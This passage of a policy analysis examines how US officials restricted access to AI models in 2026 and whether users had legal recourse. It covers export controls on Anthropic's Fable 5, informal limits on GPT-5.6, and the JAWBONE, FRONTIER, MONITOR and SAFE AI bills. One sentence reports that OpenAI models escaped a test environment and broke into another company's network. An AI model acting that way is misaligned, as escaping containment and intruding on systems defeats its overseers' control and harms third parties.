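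Claims for lost business face other obstacles. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for many wrongs by its employees, but it excludes claims for interference with contract rights, which is the claim a customer like Legion would bring. It also excludes claims based on decisions that involve policy judgment. Suing Lutnick personally under state law would not avoid these exclusions, because another statute normally replaces an official with the United States as the defendant if he was doing his job.

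The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes for public use. A customer that lost access to a model might argue that the government had taken its contract. The Supreme Court rejected nearly the same argument in Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States (1923). Omnia had a contract to buy steel plate below the market price. During the First World War, the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output for the year and told it not to fill Omnia's order. The Court held that the government owed the steelmaker for the steel but owed Omnia nothing, because it had only frustrated Omnia's contract, not taken it.

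The argument is even weaker for export controls, because the government does not take the product. In Mitchell Arms v. United States (1993), a company lost its permits to import assault rifles, and a federal appeals court held that it had no property right in a trade that the government could always restrict.

Foreign users abroad have weaker constitutional claims. In 2020, in a later round of the dispute over HIV funding, the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating outside the United States have no First Amendment rights. Foreigners living in the country do have those rights. So a Canadian employee of an American firm might have a stronger constitutional claim after moving from Toronto to San Jose, though the order of 12 June barred that employee in both places.

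Under Buckhannon v. West Virginia (2001), a plaintiff usually cannot recover its legal fees if the government gives it what it wanted without a court order, because the plaintiff does not count as the winner. If Legion's suit had helped persuade Lutnick to lift the controls, Legion would still have had to pay its own lawyers.

### An explanation from neither side

For many users, the more basic problem is finding out who denied them access and why. A company left out of the GPT-5.6 preview would have heard from OpenAI that the government requested the limit, and from the White House that the choice was OpenAI's. OpenAI had no duty to explain its choice of customers, and officials had issued no decision that they were required to explain.

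Five Democratic senators presumably did not know either whether officials had asked for the limits on GPT-5.6, insisted on them or merely agreed to them. In a letter that Senator Schiff's office (2026) published on 3 August, they wrote only that OpenAI had limited the model "following discussions with the Administration". They asked for the legal basis for any model changes that officials had demanded "formally or informally", including under the prospect of an export control, and how companies could rebut a finding and appeal.

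Users of Fable 5 were better off, because a signed letter existed and the press soon published it. But when the controls ended, Lutnick's public explanation was a post saying that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Customers could not learn from the post what had been wrong or what might cause the next withdrawal.

RUSI compares this with European law, under which the EU's AI Office can also demand access to models, but under published articles of the AI Act. RUSI asks who sets the tiers of access in the American system, on what criteria, and what recourse those "on the wrong side of the line" have.

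### Whether politics and the market fill the gap

There are serious arguments against letting users sue. Even without lawsuits, customers can leave a developer that treats them badly, reporters can expose officials, Congress can question them, and voters can remove them. Judges also know little about hacking tools, and letting every disappointed customer sue could make officials slow to act in an emergency.

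Developers do respond to market pressure. After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic planned to include it in ordinary subscriptions only until 7 July, which gave customers fewer free days than it had first offered (TweakTown, *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days*). Users complained, and within hours of the deadline the company extended the period to 12 July (Android Authority, *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today*, 2026). It later extended it again, to 19 July (Anthropic, *Claude Fable models on your plan*).

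That worked because the decision was Anthropic's. Customers who were angry about the June order could punish only Anthropic, which had opposed it. Those who moved to OpenAI found its next model limited two weeks later. The senators warned that customers might turn to Chinese models, and noted that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after 12 June. One share price is weak evidence, but officials who want America to lead in AI have reason to care about that risk. This gives customers some indirect influence over the government if enough of them leave.

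The press has done more, since most of what outsiders know about the GPT-5.6 request, the April objection to Mythos and the August framework comes from reporters with unnamed sources. Publicity may also have helped end the Fable 5 controls after 18 days, although nobody can separate its effect from that of Anthropic's concessions.

Congress has moved more slowly. A House committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler of BIS in July. In their August letter, five senators asked how the administration made its decisions and requested answers within 30 days. One of them, Mark Kelly, had said in June that he agreed with the administration about the danger of the models. As members of the minority, the senators cannot compel a reply. Democrats won the November midterms, so from January they will hold the majority and their committees will be able to demand documents.

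These checks may be more useful than a lawsuit against a restriction as large as the one on Fable 5. They are much weaker for a single company, particularly a foreign one, whose employees cannot vote in American elections. A reporter or senator can take up the company's case only if it knows that officials were involved, and it may never find out if they removed it from a partner list in private.

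## Proposals to make pressure visible and open to challenge

A company that loses access to a model needs to know that officials were involved before it can challenge them in court. Since June 2026, members of Congress and advocacy groups have proposed publishing officials' requests, giving people a right to sue over coercion, and replacing informal pressure with formal powers to block a dangerous model. None of these proposals had become law by early December. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

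### Publishing the requests

The five Democratic senators sent their 3 August letter to Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio, the White House chief of staff, and the heads of the two White House offices that had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Two of the nine questions, in the copy released by Senator Schiff's office, relate directly to the events of June. The senators asked how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak, or a flaw that a developer can fix, from a capability that makes a model unacceptably risky, which was the subject of much of the disagreement over Fable 5. They also asked how officials record the changes they demand from developers, so as to comply with the Freedom of Information Act and the Federal Records Act. A phone call leaves no document for a journalist to request unless somebody takes notes.

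The senators asked for an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary. One of them, Mark Warner, is vice chair of the Senate intelligence committee, according to his office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). The administration does not appear to have published a reply. Even a complete reply would have described general policy, so a security firm left out of the GPT-5.6 preview would still not have known whether officials had removed it from the list.

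A standing duty to disclose would help more. The Center for American Progress wants mandatory disclosure whenever the government tries to restrict a model. According to *Jawboning Little Tech*, a post by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the free speech group FIRE and the libertarian Cato Institute have each proposed making officials report their contacts with technology companies about speech.

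The most developed proposal is in the Justice Against Weaponized Bureaucratic Overreach to Networked Expression (JAWBONE) Act, which Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Ron Wyden introduced in the Senate on 11 June, the day before Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. LegiScan's *JAWBONE Act* (2026) lists it as S. 4749. The text as introduced, U.S. Senate's *JAWBONE Act* (2026), would require agencies to report, at least every 120 days, their communications with broadcasters, online platforms and AI providers about expression on those services. The White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy would then publish a searchable summary of each communication, including any request for a change, "whether implied or express".

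The log would have worked only partly for GPT-5.6. Officials could have argued that their conversation with OpenAI didn't belong in it because they had discussed hacking rather than expression, or because the conversation was classified. If they had reported it, the 120 days would have run until late October, more than three months after the model's public release. One of the two offices that made the request also runs the website, and it would have decided what to redact in consultation with the budget office.

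The bill has some checks on this. Both parties' leaders on two congressional committees would see the unredacted record at least once a year. Developers could file complaints about coercion, which would go to those leaders and to the inspector general of the official's agency. But the White House has no inspector general, so a complaint about its staff would reach only Congress.

The directive of 12 June would probably have stayed out of the log, because the bill exempts enforcement of federal law. The press published the letter within days, so a log entry for it matters less than one for the earlier calls, in which officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models. Outsiders still cannot reconstruct those calls, and officials would probably have claimed the same exemption for them.

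### A right to sue over coercion

The JAWBONE Act would also make it illegal for federal officials to coerce, or try to coerce, an AI provider into taking a "content action". For AI, that includes changing what a system generates and limiting a user's interaction with it. Limiting interaction could include restricting who may use a model, and a plaintiff would then have less need to argue that access is speech under the First Amendment. The ban applies to any federal officer or employee, so a plaintiff would not have to prove that a White House office is an agency.

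The bill defines "coerce" as taking a harmful action against the company, threatening one, or implying that one is possible. It sets no minimum size for the threat and covers failed attempts. This would put into statute something close to Lakier's reading of NRA v. Vullo. Plaintiffs would not have to prove how strong a private threat was, though anyone seeking damages would still have to connect it to a loss.

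Judges would weigh eight factors, three of them from the Second Circuit's list in Vullo. The other five are whether the communication was private, whether it disclaimed legal force, whether it contained useful facts, whether it was meant to help the company obey the law, and whether it led the company to act against its own policies. The last factor would help a plaintiff in the GPT-5.6 case, because OpenAI said publicly that it did not want such a process to become its normal practice. The plaintiff would still have to show that officials had at least implied a penalty.

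The bill would change the remedies more than it would change the definition of coercion. A winning plaintiff could recover legal fees and damages, which are nearly impossible to get now, and the government would normally pay on the official's behalf. The sponsors' announcement, Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Wyden Introduce Legislation to Guard First Amendment Speech Rights*, criticizes the dismissal of cases when officials leave office or administrations change. A damages claim survives both. A security firm could therefore sue in August over 13 days in June and July, even though an injunction would come too late to help.

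Cruz said the bill would give standing to people who believe officials harmed their speech, according to Roll Call's *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026). Congress can create a right to sue, but it cannot guarantee standing, because the Constitution still requires a real injury that the defendant caused, as the Supreme Court held in TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021). The bill's more useful provision lets a judge give the plaintiff up to 30 days to collect evidence on standing, and 30 more for good cause, before deciding whether to dismiss the case on that ground at the government's request. The security firm could use that time to ask for the messages between the White House and OpenAI, which are the evidence it most lacks.

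The bill would have done little for Legion LegalTech. Commerce would have defended its directive as enforcement of federal export law, which the bill exempts as long as the action does not violate the First Amendment. Officials would have to prove that the exemption applied, so Legion could at least have made them defend the directive in court. The bill does not cover state officials, so it would not have applied to the Missouri attorney general's letters about how chatbots ranked Trump, the clearest known attempt to change a model's output.

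### The vote in committee

The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill 18 to 10 on 16 September, with three Democrats joining the Republicans. The full Senate does not appear to have voted on it.

Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted to take AI providers out of the provisions on communications. She argued that because there are no federal safety standards for AI, an official who raises a safety problem has no law to enforce and cannot use the exemption. She said that if an Energy Department employee asked a company to stop its model from explaining how to enrich uranium, the request could be illegal and the employee could be sued. Cruz disagreed but promised to work with her on the question.

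Cantwell's example overstates what the bill prohibits, because the bill forbids coercion and the employee only asked a question. But the definition includes implied threats, and an employee of a department that buys AI systems might well wonder whether a developer would take the question as one. Her point is stronger for a case like GPT-5.6. If officials had believed the model was dangerous and wanted to mention export controls, the bill would have pushed them to use the controls openly or not mention them, which Cruz and Wyden may consider an advantage.

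Cantwell's amendment, which failed by 15 votes to 13, would also have removed the public log and required a judge to find that any consent decree under the act was in the public interest. The settlement of Murthy v. Missouri shows why she might want a judge to review these decrees. An administration that agrees with the people suing over its predecessor's conduct has little reason to bargain hard, and under this bill it could agree to pay them.

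Supporters of the bill include the Knight First Amendment Institute, which urged the Senate to pass it quickly, and NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies. Techdirt's *Wyden And Cruz Team Up On A Bill To Stop Government Jawboning* (2026) calls some of the premises behind the bill "silly and nonsensical" but the text itself "not bad". Eric Schmitt, a Republican from Missouri, has a harsher proposal, which Cruz promised to take up at the committee's next session. It would punish social media platforms that made content decisions based on government communications by removing their legal protection under Section 230, except where the communications served legitimate law enforcement or national security purposes.

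### An order to officials

Presidents can also restrain their own officials without Congress. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14149, *Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship*. It forbids conduct by federal officials that would "unconstitutionally abridge the free speech of any American citizen", and directed the attorney general to investigate the Biden administration's conduct. The Murthy consent decree opens with an accusation taken from this order.

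The order has mostly affected cases about past conduct, such as the settlements with the Murthy plaintiffs and others who sued over the Biden administration's actions. It is hard to find a case in which the order stopped current officials from pressuring a company. While it was in force, Bondi's department asked Facebook and Apple for removals, Carr warned broadcasters about Kimmel, and federal judges ruled against officials in the Chicago Facebook, Media Matters and Anthropic cases.

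The order forbids only what the Constitution already forbids, and leaves officials to judge where persuasion becomes coercion. Like the June 2026 order on AI, it gives nobody a right to enforce it. It does not require officials to record their requests or tell companies that they may refuse. A more useful order would include measures a16z suggests: a list of the officials who may contact companies, a formal process for doing so, and public reports. The FBI did part of this in July 2024, when it published guidance emphasising that a platform's response to its information is voluntary. If a White House official had sincerely told OpenAI the same thing at the start of the June conversation, OpenAI would have had much less reason to think it needed permission. However, a president can revoke such an order at any time, so it would offer the least protection when officials most wanted to ignore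 it.

### Replacing requests with law

Four bills would give the government an open power to stop a model. The frontier AI newsletter Transformer compared three of them on 4 December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) note in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and leave stronger state laws in place.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the original FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which went to committee on 23 July with three sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its emergency procedure is the most detailed of any of these proposals. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Trahan's office, explains that a developer could request a fast hearing at which the commerce secretary would have to justify an order already issued. The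 developer could then go to the federal trial court in Washington and appeal to the D.C. Circuit. Congress would receive every order. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version, which sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and outside verification organisations would do the testing, as under FRONTIER. Hashim and colleagues describe the bill as a full licensing regime that in effect makes the administration's current practice official.

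Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and then a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models against government standards, both before internal use and before release. The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and CAISI could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. Emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most other provisions would take 18 months.

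House members unveiled the **AI Kill Switch Act** in July, after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's network. The bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. Hashim and colleagues do not count it among the three serious bills now under consideration.

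| Bill | Who could stop a model | On what ground | Who could challenge it | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER (July text) | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | The developer, at a fast hearing and then in court | Revised, pending in the House |
| MONITOR | New Commerce regulator | No approval for release | The developer, by ordinary court review unless the bill excludes it | Just introduced in the Senate |
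| SAFE AI | Commerce secretary | Unacceptable danger, or in an emergency a "serious and immediate" one | Sponsors promise "due process" | Discussion draft |
| AI Kill Switch | Federal government | Risk posed by the model | Ordinary court review unless the bill excludes it | Proposed in July, not law |

Ordinary court review is more useful than it may appear, because a signed refusal to approve a model is a final agency action. A court could examine the reasons for it under the Administrative Procedure Act, which it could not do with June's export controls. A customer that could show its own loss might also be able to challenge a refusal, since it could trace the loss to a formal decision. Deadlines, one of the Freedman safeguards, are just as important, but Hashim and colleagues mention none for ruling on a model under either MONITOR or SAFE.

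Under the July FRONTIER text, Anthropic would have had a hearing over Fable 5. It could have presented its tests showing that weaker public models found the same flaws, and Commerce would have had to explain why Fable 5 posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Amazon's finding, as Anthropic and most outside specialists described it, would have had trouble meeting that standard. The text would also have made this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of such a risk. But Lutnick's letter cited a different danger, the model's use by foreign military intelligence services, so the clause might not have stopped him from sending it.

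Under MONITOR, customers who had to wait for GPT-5.6 would have had a named regulator and a decision, but they might not have received the model any sooner. FRONTIER and SAFE would have let officials order a delay if they could show enough danger, but neither clearly forbids officials from asking for one. Officials may still prefer to ask, as they did in June even though they already had a formal power.

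A licensing power can make requests more forceful. Broadcasters can appeal the Federal Communications Commission's licensing decisions in court, but commission officials still got their way through a list of songs and comments on a podcast. If Congress lets a regulator hold up every new model, developers will have another reason to agree to whatever the regulator suggests. A licensing law would therefore need to be paired with something like the JAWBONE Act. A frontier AI law would also partly answer Cantwell's objection to that act, because safety officials would have a federal law to enforce.

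Progress in Congress has been slow. In September, Trahan pressed the House committee to take up the bill as an alternative to federal governance that is "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" (Whitford, 2026, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*). That month, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

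Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is weaker than FRONTIER and might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is now. That is a serious criticism of a company that promotes itself on safety, though such a bill is roughly what one would expect from the only developer whose models a government letter has taken off the market.

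### Whether to keep some informality

Formal orders can be fast. The directive of 12 June was a formal order, and it reached Anthropic about a day after Amazon's warning. Yet speed is the usual argument for informal requests, and the Federation of American Scientists also makes it for voluntary rules. If a developer learns that its model can be used to attack hospitals, officials may need to act before a hearing. That is a good reason to let them act first and justify themselves soon afterwards, as the July FRONTIER text would have done, but it doesn't explain why a company should never get a justification.

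Secrecy is another reason for informality, since publicly describing a working attack would help attackers. But judges handle classified evidence in closed sessions, and the senators' request for a classified annex shows that officials can give their reasons without making them public.

Officials' limited technical capacity, which worried Frazier and Rozenshtein, is a better argument for caution. Congress could easily write a standard for hacking ability that is out of date within a year, while officials can adjust each new request. But their limited capacity also makes those requests less reliable. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's testers had a higher opinion of the company's safeguards in June than Lutnick did.

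Some also fear that any statute will lead to permanent licensing, a concern Sacks reportedly raised with Trump even about a voluntary review. Licensing systems tend to outlast the emergencies that produced them, and large developers can afford the lawyers and testers needed for approval more easily than small ones.

Those who want to replace informal pressure object to it for different reasons. Conner worries about favouritism, Ball about unknown criteria, and the senators about losing customers to Chinese models. Other groups think voluntary arrangements require too little of the companies. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, ARI (2026) and allied organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, argued that companies' voluntary transparency will keep falling short without binding federal standards. Such standards would give officials more power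 over developers, whereas a bill that met Conner's concerns would mainly limit how officials use the power they have.

Some critics of informal pressure do not want a licensing law either. SpeechMap's comparison with the licensing of printing presses would also be an argument against such a law. The investors at a16z argue that a startup can rarely refuse an official or afford a lawsuit, but they also count the growing patchwork of AI regulation among the burdens on small companies. They would keep some private contact, because officials may know about security risks that a startup would not otherwise hear about. For people with this view, the JAWBONE Act without a frontier AI law is close to the ideal result. Officials could still warn a developer about its model and publish their reasons, but if the developer released it anyway, they could stop the release only under an existing law.
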